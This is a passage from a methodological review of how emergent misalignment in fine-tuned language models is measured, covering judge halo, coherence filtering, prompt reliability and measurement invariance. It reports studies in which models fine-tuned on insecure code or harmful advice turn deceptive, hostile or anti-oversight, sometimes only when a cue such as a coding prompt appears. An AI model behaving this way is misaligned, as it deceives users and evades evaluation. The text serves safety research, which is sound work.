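Coherence changed far more than capability. Averaged over the thirteen datasets, the share of coherent responses fell by 26.5 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 23.0 for Ministral-3-14B. Domingues and colleagues regard this as a side effect of fine-tuning, because Qwen3-8B lost the most coherence but became only moderately misaligned. But across all eight starting models, the loss of coherence and the rise in misalignment correlate at 0.73. Without Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, which hardly lost any coherence, the correlation is 0.39. Eight models are too few to decide whether the loss of coherence is a separate side effect or is tied to misalignment. This matters because EMERGE's effective dimensionality mostly reflects differences in how susceptible the starting models are, and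 the more susceptible models may also lose more coherence.

The filter removes the direct effect of incoherence on the scores, but the researchers say it leaves a "smaller and possibly skewed subset of responses". To test for skew, they recalculated every change using only the prompts that had scored responses from both the starting model and its fine-tuned copy. The new values correlated at 1.00 with the old ones across all 752 trait scores, so losing whole prompts is not a problem.

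But each prompt has ten responses, and this check matches prompts rather than responses. Suppose a copy answers one prompt with five readable, harmless replies and five garbled ones that would have been harmful if readable. The garbled replies are discarded, so the prompt stays in the comparison with a misalignment rate of 0%. To find out how often this happens, someone would have to read a sample of the discarded responses and judge which would have been harmful if readable.

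The eight models also keep almost the same order by overall score when the coherence cut-off is 30 or 70 instead of 50. The correlations between traits could still change with the cut-off, however. Repeating the factor analysis at each cut-off would take little extra work, since the scores already exist.

### If role-playing itself breaks down

Some of the damage may be part of emergent misalignment rather than something that accompanies it. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to represent different characters and keep them distinct. On the usual persona account, fine-tuning moves the model towards a darker character and leaves this ability intact. Both changes could occur together.

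In a test of this idea, four large models played 100 characters and rated 30 moral statements from 0 to 5, ten times each. The test compared each original model with copies trained on insecure and on secure code. Training on insecure code pushed answers towards the ends of the scale. After this training, GPT-4o gave a 0 or a 5 in 73% of its answers, compared with 19% before training and 48% after training on secure code.

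The characters' answers also became less consistent when questions were repeated. Robustness, the inverse of the average spread in repeated answers, fell by 75% after training on insecure code and by 60% after training on secure code. Most of the instability therefore came from fine-tuning on code, whether secure or insecure. Answers usually varied by a single point after training on secure code, while changes of two or more points were more common after training on insecure code.

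The models seem to have kept their general ability. None of the four showed a detectable loss on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The copies of GPT-4o also made no errors in 300 attempts at a neutral lookup task that used the questionnaire's response format, so they could still follow its instructions.

Costa and Vicente looked for the same collapse in the activations of Qwen3-235B. They used the earlier formula for the effective dimensionality of trait scores to measure how many directions the activations for 1,000 characters spanned. In the final layer, this number was 10.5% lower after training on insecure code than in the original model, and about 3.5% lower after training on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the two fine-tuned copies differed by only half a percentage point, and each kind of training was run only once, so the evidence for a distinct collapse is suggestive but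 weak.

A model that can't sustain the character of a helpful assistant might become deceptive, hostile and careless together. In that case, the general factor would have a real cause inside the model, but "loss of character" would be a better name for it than "malice". Filtering out incoherent responses, or adjusting for coherence, could then remove part of what researchers want to measure.

The coherence scores suggest that this danger is limited, because a collapse of role-playing is different from a loss of readable text. GPT-4o's characters became much less consistent after training on insecure code, yet its answers to ordinary questions still averaged 95.8 out of 100 for coherence. A coherence filter would therefore leave most of that damage in the data. Qwen3-235B shows the reverse. Its average coherence fell from 98.8 to 45.6 after training on secure code and to 51.2 after training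 on insecure code. The secure-code copy was less coherent but better aligned, with an alignment score of 82.1 compared with 61.0 for the insecure-code copy. At least in this model, incoherence alone did not produce the full misalignment effect.

Missing scores complicate these averages. After training on insecure code, only 140 of Qwen3.5's 240 responses received a valid alignment score. Costa and Vicente excluded DeepSeek-V3.1 because its fine-tuned copies answered most questions in code, and the judge could score only 18 of the 240 responses from the insecure-code copy.

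They suggest a more direct test of the hypothesis, which is to train a model on harmful data while also training it to keep its original answers when playing characters. If the model still became broadly misaligned, the collapse of role-playing would not be necessary for emergent misalignment.

### Comparing the remedies

How a study counts incoherent responses can matter more than whether it filters them. The table applies four counting rules to the invented example, in which the true correlation between the traits is zero and incoherence occurs at random. In the second column, the average misalignment rate is 50% instead of 10%.

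| Treatment of incoherent responses | Correlation at an average rate of 10% | Correlation at an average rate of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Judge marks half as misaligned | 0.57 | 0 |
| Dropped from the total | 0 | 0 |
| Kept in the total as not misaligned | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| Kept in the total as misaligned | 0.87 | 0.67 |

Keeping filtered responses in the total and counting them as not misaligned is sensible for comparing average rates, but it is a poor choice for a factor analysis of badly misaligned copies because every garbled response lowers all the trait scores together. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule so that every condition has the same denominator. In the study, a Gemini model received harmful financial or sports advice in its prompt, either as earlier answers to imitate or as documents to consult. The answers to imitate produced 30.0 and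 31.6 percentage points more misalignment than the documents. With no filter, the gaps were 34.4 and 33.4 points, which supports the same conclusion.

A researcher can bound the misalignment rate without guessing what the incoherent responses would have been. Counting them all as aligned gives the lowest possible rate, and counting them all as misaligned gives the highest. If 80% of responses are coherent and a quarter of those are misaligned, the rate lies between 20% and 40%. The same two assumptions do not bound a correlation. In the first column of the table, they give correlations of 0.08 and 0.87, but the true correlation is zero.

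Bounds are more useful for checking an order reversal, such as the one in EMERGE between Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B. Deception rates rose by 35 points in Gemma and 24 in Llama, while their shares of coherent responses fell by about 14 and 11 points. If those losses were spread evenly over the traits, and all of Gemma's lost responses were honest while all of Llama's were deceptive, Gemma's rise would shrink to about 25 points and Llama's would grow to about 27. Similar assumptions would remove the gap in anti-human sentiment. This pattern is unlikely, but the reversal does depend on the lost responses being fairly similar to the remaining ones.

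Log-probability measures do away with incoherent responses, because the model writes nothing. The researcher fixes a misaligned answer and an aligned answer to each question in advance and calculates how probable the model finds each one. Nadaf uses the difference as his main measure. (EMERGE's software offers similar measures, but the published results do not use them.)

The drawback is that fine-tuning on almost anything can change these probabilities. In Nadaf's experiments, a mixture of bad data raised the log-probability of the misaligned answers by 128 units, and a harmless mixture of the same size raised it by 115. Yet a judge rated 26.9% of responses misaligned after the bad mixture and 1.0% after the harmless one. The aligned answers also became more probable, for reasons Nadaf could not identify. A factor analysis of such scores might mostly detect how far each copy had moved from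 its starting model, so each copy's scores would need to have those of a harmless control subtracted.

The remaining option is to treat coherence as a nuisance factor by measuring it for every copy and removing the variation in trait scores that it predicts. In the invented example, this lowers the correlation from 0.57 to zero. Coherence is best measured on separate, neutral prompts, so that the coherence score and the trait scores don't share the same quirks of wording. Noise in the coherence score would leave some of the false correlation behind.

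Dropping incoherent responses and then adjusting for coherence seems the most suitable of these methods for a factor analysis, provided the researcher reports results with and without the adjustment. If the general factor barely changes, incoherence is unlikely to explain it. If the factor shrinks, either incoherence was inflating the correlations or a single process was causing both incoherence and misalignment. To help distinguish these explanations, the researcher could train copies of the model on harmless data until they lose as much coherence as the misaligned copies. If their trait scores also rose together, it would be more likely that incoherence was inflating the correlations.

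## How a language-model judge creates or hides factors

A judge scores the responses that remain after a coherence filter removes the garbled ones, and its mistakes can raise or lower the apparent number of factors. Mistakes that affect many traits at once raise the correlations between those traits, so separate traits can look like one factor. If a mistake affects only one trait, it lowers that trait's correlations with the others, so a facet can look like a separate trait.

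### Halo

In the halo effect, a rater's overall impression influences ratings of particular qualities. Psychologists have known about it in human raters since the 1920s. A judge model may show the same effect by rating a rude response as deceptive as well as toxic, even if every statement in it is true.

Suppose that several traits are independent across models and each has a variance of 1. The judge adds the same impression to all of a model's trait scores, and this impression has variance v and nothing to do with the traits. Each score then has a variance of 1 + v, and any two scores have a covariance of v, so they correlate at

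v / (1 + v)

A v of 0.25 gives a correlation of 0.2, and a v of 1 gives 0.5. Halo, like incoherence, is a shared cause of the scores, so a one-factor model fits them perfectly.

Halo also makes real factors harder to tell apart. In the invented set with separate hostility and unreliability factors, traits correlated at 0.8 within a group and 0.6 between groups. A shared impression with a variance of 0.36 would raise these correlations to 0.85 and 0.71, and the correlation between the two factors would appear to be 0.83 instead of 0.75.

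Halo is most direct when a judge scores one response on every trait. In the EMERGE benchmark each prompt belongs to a single trait, so the judge never scores the same response for both deception and toxicity. A bad impression of one response affects only one trait score, and it largely averages out over hundreds of prompts. But a fine-tuned copy's responses may all share a feature, such as a boastful tone, and the judge may mark it down on every rubric. Then v is the variance between copies in the average impression their responses make on the judge.

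### Halo in essay scoring

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a preregistered audit published in August, measured halo in twelve language models. The models scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school exam on five competencies, giving all five scores in one reply. Because the audit used student essays rather than misaligned behaviour, it is better evidence about the mechanism of halo than about its size in misalignment scores.

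Good essays tend to be good in every respect, so raw correlations between the competencies prove little about the judge. Sunkavalli fitted a statistical model that predicted each score from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of the competency, and then correlated the residuals, the parts of the scores that the model did not predict. The residual correlations averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. In the formula above, 0.264 corresponds to a v of 0.36. If scores for eight unrelated traits had that correlation, their Cronbach's alpha would be 0.74, above the usual threshold.

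The planned comparison put trained human raters at 0.148, but they had scored different essays, in English, on different scales. In a later check, the judges scored the same English essays as the human raters, on the same qualities. The median judge had a residual correlation of 0.19 on one set of essays and 0.37 on the other. The two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. Sunkavalli treats the later check as the authoritative estimate and finds no credible evidence that the judges' halo exceeds that of trained humans. Whether it does remains an open question, partly because the check was an unplanned response to criticism of the first comparison.

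Someone analysing misaligned traits needs to know whether halo is present, and as much halo as human raters show would be enough to inflate a general factor. The audit also shows how much the estimate of halo depends on which scores the model is fitted to. The human raters' residual correlations were 0.00–0.26 when Sunkavalli fitted the model to their scores alone, and 0.36–0.59 when the fit included the judges' scores. It would therefore make no sense to subtract 0.264 from the correlations between misaligned traits.

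Changing the judge partway through a study can raise the correlations between traits, as halo does. Differences in severity are harmless if the same judge scores every model, because correlations ignore average levels. But judges can differ widely in severity, even between versions. Sunkavalli found that Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores were 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5's on a 1,000-point scale, or 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores. If researchers scored half of their fine-tuned copies before an update of this size and half after it, and the update shifted every trait equally, it would add 0.74²/4 = 0.14 to the variance of each standardised score. Traits that are otherwise unrelated would then correlate at 0.14/1.14 = 0.12.

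### Separate requests and overlapping rubrics

Asking the judge about each trait in a separate request can reduce halo. When Sunkavalli tried this with the six cheapest judges, five improved, and the median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. This test was not preregistered, and about half of the halo remained. The judge still reads the whole essay each time, so the same impression can affect each score.

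Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared the two procedures on a larger scale, using 5,003 response-criterion pairs from seven benchmarks with human labels. Three language-model judges assessed one criterion at a time in the main runs and a whole rubric at once in others. The main conclusions about the judges' accuracy and shared errors held under both procedures. This doesn't rule out a halo effect in whole-rubric judging, because a judge can be equally accurate on each criterion under both procedures and still produce more strongly correlated scores under one of them. Judging each criterion separately multiplies the number of requests by the number of criteria but raises the cost by much less.

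Overlapping rubrics make trait scores correlate even when the judge scores each trait in a separate request. If the rubrics for deception and hallucination both penalise false statements, a single false statement counts towards both traits. The scores then correlate even if the judge applies each rubric correctly, because they partly measure the same thing.

In EMERGE, the judge's criteria overlap somewhat because it checks responses for deception, hallucination and much of sycophancy against a known fact. The deception prompts limit this problem. Half of them tell the model the true fact and then pressure the model to deny it, so a false answer to those prompts is unlikely to come from ignorance.

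The way refusals are scored can also link traits. Domingues and colleagues count a refusal as good behaviour for toxicity, anti-human sentiment, dangerous content and CBRN, but exclude refusals from the calculation for the other four traits. Suppose half of a copy's actual answers are misaligned on every trait. If it refuses 20% of prompts, its misalignment rate is 40% on the first four traits, and if it refuses 60%, the rate is 20%. On the other four traits, the rate is 50% in both cases. Differences in how often copies refuse could therefore create a factor that affects only the first four traits.

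Refusals could explain the clearest order reversal in EMERGE, in which Gemma-3-12B became more deceptive than Llama-3.3-70B but less anti-human, by 11 percentage points. After fine-tuning, Gemma's overall refusal rate rose by 2.5 points and Llama's fell by 4.1. If refusal rates changed equally for every trait, and each added refusal replaced an anti-human answer while each lost refusal became one, refusals would account for 6.6 of the 11 points. A larger change on the anti-human prompts could account for the whole gap. Comparing the two traits only on prompts that the models answered would remove this problem.

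However, refusals are unlikely to explain EMERGE's general pattern, because changes in hallucination and toxicity are almost perfectly correlated across the starting models even though a refusal affects the two scores differently.

### How poor measurement hides a facet

Random error in a judge's scores lowers correlations, an effect called attenuation. If a score's reliability is the reliable share of its variance, and the errors in two scores are unrelated, then

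observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Suppose that one factor explains 80% of the reliable variance in each of eight trait scores, so the traits truly correlate at 0.8. Seven of the scores have a reliability of 0.9, but deception has a reliability of only 0.4. The seven scores then correlate with one another at 0.72 and with deception at 0.48. The factor explains 72% of the total variance in each of the seven but only 32% in deception, so deception looks like a separate trait even though it is as much a facet of the factor as the others.

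The second principal component in this example has a weight of 0.97 on deception and accounts for 8% of the variance, close to the 0.86 and 9.8% for EMERGE's second component. A poorly measured facet could therefore produce much the same pattern as a separate trait.

Domingues and colleagues chose their judges by comparing several candidates with one person's labels for 425 responses. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Agreement was reportedly lowest for deception (kappas of 0.36–0.44) and CBRN (0.30), the traits that dominate the second and third components, so these components may reflect poor measurement.

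The kappas are weak evidence by themselves. The 425 responses are about 53 per trait, which would give each kappa a margin of error of roughly 0.25. There was only one annotator, so some of the disagreements may be the annotator's mistakes. Kappa also tends to be low when one outcome is rare, as harmful answers about weapons are. If an annotator and a judge each flag 10 of 100 responses, and 4 of those are the same, they agree on 88% of the responses but kappa is only 0.33.

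Kappa measures agreement on single responses, while a factor analysis uses rates calculated from thousands of responses, so the judge's random errors nearly cancel. Resampling the prompts would have revealed any large random errors, but it barely changed EMERGE's scores.

Even a large bias can be harmless if it is the same for every copy. Suppose a judge flags 60% of deceptive responses and 20% of honest ones. If half of the responses are deceptive, its kappa is 0.4, about the level in question. The measured rate is then

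measured rate = 0.2 + 0.4 × true rate

This compresses every copy's score in the same way, so apart from a little extra sampling noise, the correlations do not change.

A judge's errors can hide a facet only if their rate differs from copy to copy. For example, a judge may miss lies in formal prose, and some copies may write more formally than others. Adding more prompts will not average these errors out.

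Errors of this kind would matter much more for CBRN than for deception, because CBRN scores vary much less. Across the eight starting models, the average changes have a standard deviation of about 0.05 for CBRN and 0.19 for deception. If copy-specific errors had a standard deviation of 0.03 for both traits, they would make up roughly 30% of the variance in the CBRN averages and less than 3% in the deception averages. As explained earlier, noise would have to make up about a fifth of the variance in deception before deception could count as a facet of EMERGE's general factor, which would take errors with a standard deviation of about 0.08. Poor judging is therefore a plausible explanation for the CBRN component but a less convincing one for the deception component.

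Attenuation and halo can also cancel each other. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, constructed 210 short science answers whose correct marks were known in advance, and Claude Haiku 4.5 marked them against ten-item checklists. Among the 180 answers with usable verdicts, the judge got 4.7% of the individual verdicts wrong. Internal consistency, calculated with a version of alpha for yes-or-no scores, was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones.

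In Zhu's simulations, independent errors at the same rates lowered the figure to 0.470 on average. The judge's actual errors clustered by question and within answers, which raised the figure again. A judge can therefore make many errors without changing the average correlation. Analysts sometimes correct for attenuation by dividing a correlation by the square root in the formula above. This corrects only for random error, and it also enlarges any halo already in the correlation.

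### When each factor has its own scoring method

Shared method variance is correlation between scores that comes from measuring them the same way. Its sources include halo and scoring software. In the item-response study of 134 released models, the three factors correspond closely to how each benchmark scores responses.

| Factor | Benchmarks | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard | Language models |
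| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | String matching |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity model and a classifier |

String matching searches a response for set phrases, such as a stock apology. It may miss a refusal that the model puts in its own words, and it may count a response as a refusal when the model apologises and then helps anyway. If models differ in how often they use the stock phrases, their scores on both string-matched benchmarks will rise or fall together, whatever the models do about harmful requests.

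A language-model judge could help create the negative correlation between HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard. If some models surround their answers with warnings, and the judge tends to mistake these answers for refusals, those models would score higher on HarmBench, which rewards refusing, and lower on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering.

The match between factors and methods could also be a coincidence. If someone divided eight benchmarks at random into groups of four, two and two, the string-matched pair would form its own group one time in 14. The truthfulness pair is weaker evidence because its two benchmarks use different kinds of scorer. Scoring methods also cannot explain all of the correlations, because the contextual harm factor correlates at 0.65 with refusal strictness even though the two are scored differently.

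Fonseca Rivera and colleagues do not test this explanation. They checked whether the factors depended on the extraction method and on their two-stage analysis, but in every check they used the scores from each benchmark's own scorer. They argue that measurement error biases their correlations towards zero, which would make their estimates of shared structure conservative. This holds for random error, but a shared scoring method can raise correlations.

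Random error is probably a minor problem here. When the researchers collected responses from the same models again, the verdict changed on a median of 25% of TruthfulQA questions, compared with 2.8% for Do-Not-Answer. But if the changes were independent across TruthfulQA's 817 questions, they would move a model's overall pass rate by a standard deviation of only 1.2 percentage points.

The explanation would be easy to test because the researchers have released the responses. Someone could score AdvBench and Health-ORSC with a language-model judge, score HarmBench and SORRY-Bench by string matching, and repeat the factor analysis. If the contextual harm factor depended on string matching, its two benchmarks would no longer form a separate factor.

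### Measuring several traits with several methods

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a general way to look for shared method variance. In their multitrait-multimethod design, researchers measure every trait with every method and examine all the correlations together. The table gives an invented example with two traits and two judges.

| | Deception, judge A | Toxicity, judge A | Deception, judge B |
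|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, judge A | 0.55 | | |
| Deception, judge B | 0.70 | 0.35 | |
| Toxicity, judge B | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

The two judges' scores for the same trait correlate at 0.70. This should be the highest figure in the table, since otherwise the scores would depend more on the judge than on the trait. Deception and toxicity correlate at 0.55 when one judge scores both, but at 0.35 when a different judge scores each. The 0.20 difference is halo specific to one judge. A researcher with only one judge would report 0.55 and could not tell that it was inflated.

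Averaging the two judges' scores lowers the correlation between the traits only from 0.55 to 0.53, because it reduces halo, which lowers the correlation, but also random noise, which raises it. A better remedy is to correlate different traits scored by different judges. EMERGE averages the results of Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4.1-mini, but each judge scored every trait, so an analyst could correlate one judge's deception scores with the other's toxicity scores, and do the same for every other pair of traits.

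*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applied Campbell and Fiske's criteria to language models, though it measured personality rather than misalignment. The study had models play 75 well-known characters and public figures, along with 200 users inferred from chat logs. It measured six personality traits, such as assertiveness and respectfulness, in three ways: a questionnaire the persona answered about itself, choices between scripted options with fixed scores, and free answers scored by a language-model judge.

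Measurements of the same trait by different methods should correlate more strongly than measurements of different traits. This held in 68% of tests for the well-known personas and in 75% and 63% for the two sets of chat users, so the traits were partly distinguishable. The judged answers also correlated less strongly with the questionnaire than the scripted choices did (0.71 against 0.80 for the well-known personas). Zhang and colleagues say this is what they would expect if the judge added noise.

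Scripted choices and judged answers probably have different errors, so agreement between them is more informative than agreement between two similar judges. But the same model produced the answers for all three methods. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria cannot separate a persona's traits from the model's general response style.

Agreement between judges has a similar limit, because two judges can share the same halo. The correlations in the table could arise in two ways. The true trait could account for 70% of the variance in each score, with the two traits correlated at 0.5. Or the traits could be unrelated, with the true trait accounting for 35% of the variance and an impression common to both judges accounting for another 35%. In both cases, a further 20% comes from an impression specific to one judge and 10% is noise. The two judges agree equally well either way, so we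 can't tell from the table whether deception and toxicity are related.

Shared errors appear to be common. Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven sets of graded criteria they tested, though they note that noisy labels or a shared tendency to score low could explain this. They found stronger evidence in the most confident mistakes of Jev, a fast model that chooses from fixed answers without writing any text. The language-model judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts on these cases, while independent errors would have produced about 50%. More expensive models from the same companies repeated the mistakes too. Choosing judges from different companies, as EMERGE does, therefore gives only limited protection against shared errors.

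Human labels do not solve the problem, since human raters show halo too. A better test would use responses whose traits are known by construction, as in Zhu's study. Researchers could write four versions of each response: honest and polite, honest and rude, deceptive and polite, and deceptive and rude. If a judge rated the honest but rude version as more deceptive than the honest and polite one, the difference would be halo, because both versions make the same true statements. This test would work even if every judge shared the same bias.

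## Prompt wording, prompt choice and context

Even a perfectly accurate judge can only score the answers it receives, and those depend on the prompts. If the prompts for two traits share a format, anything that changes how a model handles that format will move both scores together. A trait whose prompts have their own format can look separate for the same reason.

Both problems could arise in EMERGE. Every anti-human prompt presents a statement, such as one opposing human oversight of AI, and asks for the model's view of it. Of the 400 toxicity prompts, 158 do the same with toxic statements. A copy that became more likely to agree with any statement would therefore score higher on both traits. All 400 deception prompts come from one benchmark, MASK, which pressures a model to deny a fact. Gupta and colleagues object that MASK relies on role-play, which makes it hard to distinguish deceiving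 from following instructions. The deception component in EMERGE might therefore reflect how copies respond to MASK, and ruling this out would require deception prompts from other sources.

Language models tend to agree with statements in questionnaires. *GYROval* (2026) describes a study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models and 29 psychological questionnaires. Some questionnaire items are reverse-keyed, so agreeing with them indicates less of the trait. People's scores on ordinary and reverse-keyed items correlated negatively, as expected, at −0.69 to −0.82, but the models' scores correlated at +0.61 to +0.81. Response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variance in the models' answers. The bias may be smaller in free-text answers, but EMERGE's scores can't reveal it because its statements all express harmful views. Rewriting half of the statements to express the opposite view would make the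 bias detectable.

### How reliability grows with the number of prompts

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, divides the variation in scores among its sources. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) applies it to benchmarks with the AI system as the thing being measured. Leaving judges aside, each response is a sum:

response = overall mean + model + prompt + model × prompt + run

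The model part is what the researcher wants to measure. The prompt part is how much misalignment a prompt elicits from models in general, and it cancels out of comparisons between models if every model answers the same prompts. The interaction (model × prompt) arises when a prompt affects one model more than another. The run part is the difference between one model's repeated responses to the same prompt.

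With n prompts and k responses to each, the reliability of a comparison between models is

reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(interaction)/n + V(run)/(nk)]

where V is the variance of each part. Suppose 20% of all responses are misaligned. A yes-or-no score then has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Let 0.01 of this come from models, 0.03 from prompts, 0.02 from the interaction and 0.10 from runs.

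| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Total responses | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 80 | 0.73 |
| 80 | 1 | 80 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 100 | 800 | 0.79 |
| 80 | 10 | 800 | 0.96 |

Adding new prompts improves reliability more than collecting repeated responses, because repetition doesn't reduce the interaction. With the same eight prompts, reliability cannot exceed 0.80 however many responses a researcher collects. But with only one response per prompt, the researcher can't separate the interaction from run-to-run noise, so *Ask Which, Not How Good* uses three runs.

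Using too few prompts lowers the observed correlations, as a judge's random errors do. If two traits truly correlate at 0.8, eight prompts with ten responses each would give a correlation of about 0.58, while 80 prompts would give 0.77.

The formula assumes prompts are independent draws from a large pool, but many prompts are variations on one template. Suppose 0.005 of the interaction variance comes from the template and the rest from individual prompts. If every prompt uses the same template, reliability can't exceed 0.01/0.015 = 0.67, even with thousands of prompts. With three templates, the limit is 0.86. If two unrelated traits share a single template that affects both equally, their scores will correlate at 0.005/0.015 = 0.33.

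EMERGE's confidence intervals come from resampling individual prompts, so they leave out variation between templates and between source benchmarks. The narrow intervals for deception show that more MASK prompts would give much the same result, but not that another deception benchmark would.

*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) reports a case in which the prompt's contribution was small relative to other sources, including interactions between the prompt and the model. Researchers therefore have to estimate the prompt's contribution for each trait, and some traits may need many more prompts than others.

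### How far rates move with the questions

Gupta and colleagues report that many studies of emergent misalignment use about 50 questions, and some use fewer than ten. Even these counts can overstate how much the questions differ. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes one standard set of 24 questions that includes JSON and code-template variants. Another set has 20 factual questions, each asked under five system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation), some of which permit lying or offer an incentive to lie.

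*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that paraphrasing a prompt, or even adding a random token to the end, can influence emergent misalignment. A model's activations before fine-tuning predicted these effects, but much less well than they predicted differences between prompts with different meanings.

In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) trained models on harmful medical advice, with an instruction in every training prompt to answer between start and end tags. When test questions included the same instruction, a Qwen model gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time. Two rewordings of the instruction lowered the rate to 11.2% and 10.0%. Saxena concludes that the model responds to meaning rather than exact wording, but both rewordings still named the tags, so the tags themselves may have triggered many of the misaligned answers.

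Changing the questions can reverse a comparison. Domingues and colleagues ranked their thirteen datasets by the usual eight-question rate and by the average change in the eight traits, and the two rankings disagreed on 21% of dataset pairs. Copies trained on bad financial advice had a slightly higher eight-question rate than copies trained to be sycophantic (0.18 against 0.17), although their average change was less than half as large.

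### Traits that divide within themselves

Prompts grouped under one trait name may not measure the same thing. Sycophancy in EMERGE is the clearest example, since it changed by 0.248 on political prompts but by 0.005 on "Are you sure?" prompts (95% interval −0.126 to 0.033). Results also varied among the dangerous-content prompts, with a change of 0.072 for requests embedded in a longer scenario and 0.226 for the set of direct requests that changed most.

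These averages can't show whether sycophancy is one trait or two, because the correlation between two measures doesn't depend on their averages. The copies that gave way most often when challenged might also have flattered users' politics most. Some starting models may also have abandoned correct answers so often before fine-tuning that they had little room to get worse.

Correlating the three sycophancy subsets across the 104 copies would settle the matter. If political flattery correlated more strongly with anti-human sentiment than with backing down when challenged, the single sycophancy score would be combining different things. Domingues and colleagues checked only whether the subsets' averages moved in the same direction, and found that they did for every trait except sycophancy.

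### Misalignment that needs a cue

Context can have a larger effect than wording. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models that behave well on standard questions but badly when a prompt resembles their training data. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat, with three or more seeds per mixture. Even models trained on 90% insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. They then added a system prompt telling the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string.

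| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, with coding prompt | GPT-4.1, with coding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |
| Any share up to 90%, no coding prompt | below 0.4% | below 2.1% |

The cue can also be a topic. Copies of GPT-4o were trained on a set of recipes in which the fish recipes were poisonous. They gave no misaligned answers to a question about boredom on a road trip, but when the question mentioned a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of their answers were misaligned.

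This effect also occurs without harmless data mixed in. Saxena used only harmful medical examples, and models from three families gave misaligned answers 0.0–1.0% of the time without the formatting instruction and 12.2–22.8% with it. Models trained on financial advice depended less on the cue, giving misaligned answers 6–16% of the time without it.

In an invented example, a coding cue raises the rates of both deception and toxicity by 30 percentage points in half of a set of fine-tuned copies and doesn't affect the other half. All other differences between copies are independent, with a standard deviation of 5 points on each trait.

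| Prompts that contain the cue | Correlation between deception and toxicity |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| All prompts for both traits | 0.90 |
| Half of the prompts for each trait | 0.69 |
| All deception prompts, no toxicity prompts | 0 |

The same copies produce a strong common factor or none, depending on the prompts. Something in those copies does raise both traits, so the factor in the second row is not an artefact. Dubiński and colleagues stress that the cue triggers a broad range of behaviour, including harmful advice, extreme views and deception. But the factor describes susceptibility to one kind of prompt, and a model's position on it may predict little about its behaviour on other prompts.

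EMERGE filters out prompts on the training subject, which also removes many possible cues for misaligned answers. Betley and colleagues' original insecure-code model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on ordinary prompts and 65% of the time on prompts that evoked coding. The small changes EMERGE found in copies trained on insecure code may therefore understate how far their traits can rise, and may not show whether those traits rise together.

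Individual questions can also differ from the average. For GPT-4o, the overall misalignment rate under the coding prompt rose with the share of insecure code, but the rate on some questions peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. Dubiński and colleagues trained six seeds at three of the shares and found that the difference between peak and trough was larger than the uncertainty. If such questions made up most of one trait's prompts, more training could lower that trait while raising another, and the order-reversal test would wrongly indicate a second factor.

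Researchers can't list every cue in advance, but they may be able to rank prompts by risk. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) studied models trained with a prompt that openly requests or explains the bad behaviour, a method meant to stop the behaviour from appearing without that prompt. The closer a test prompt's activations were to those of the training context, the more of the behaviour returned. Activation similarity predicted this return better than text similarity alone. An analyst could calculate activation similarity for each copy and prompt, then check whether the general factor shrinks after adjusting for it.

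### Measurement invariance

A prompt set should measure the same thing in every model. Psychologists call this requirement measurement invariance, and *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) gives a formal definition from 1993. For any level of the factor, the distribution of scores must be the same in every group:

P(score | factor level, group) = P(score | factor level)

Here the groups could be starting models. Suppose one factor drives both deception and toxicity, but each unit of the factor adds 30 points of deception and 10 of toxicity in one starting model, and 10 and 30 in another. Each starting model has one copy at level 1 of the factor and one at level 2. The first model's copies score 30 on deception and 10 on toxicity at level 1, and 60 and 20 at level 2. The second model's copies score 10 and 30 at level 1, and 20 and 60 at level 2. The traits correlate perfectly within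 each starting model, but the correlation across all four copies is −0.43, even though there is only one factor.

The usual test fits a factor model to all the groups at once and adds restrictions in steps. The first step requires the same pattern of factors in each group, the second adds equal loadings (metric invariance), and the third adds equal intercepts, the scores expected at a given level of the factor (scalar invariance). If a restriction makes the fit clearly worse, that kind of invariance fails. The example above fails at the second step. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises against interpreting group differences until scalar invariance, or its equivalent for ordered categories, holds. The order reversal between Gemma and Llama has not met this standard in EMERGE, which has only thirteen copies of each starting model,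 far too few to run the test on eight traits.

Checking individual prompts needs less data. The researcher matches copies on their scores for a trait's other prompts, then looks for prompts on which one group still scores higher. Stewart and colleagues compared OpenAI and Anthropic models on HarmBench this way.

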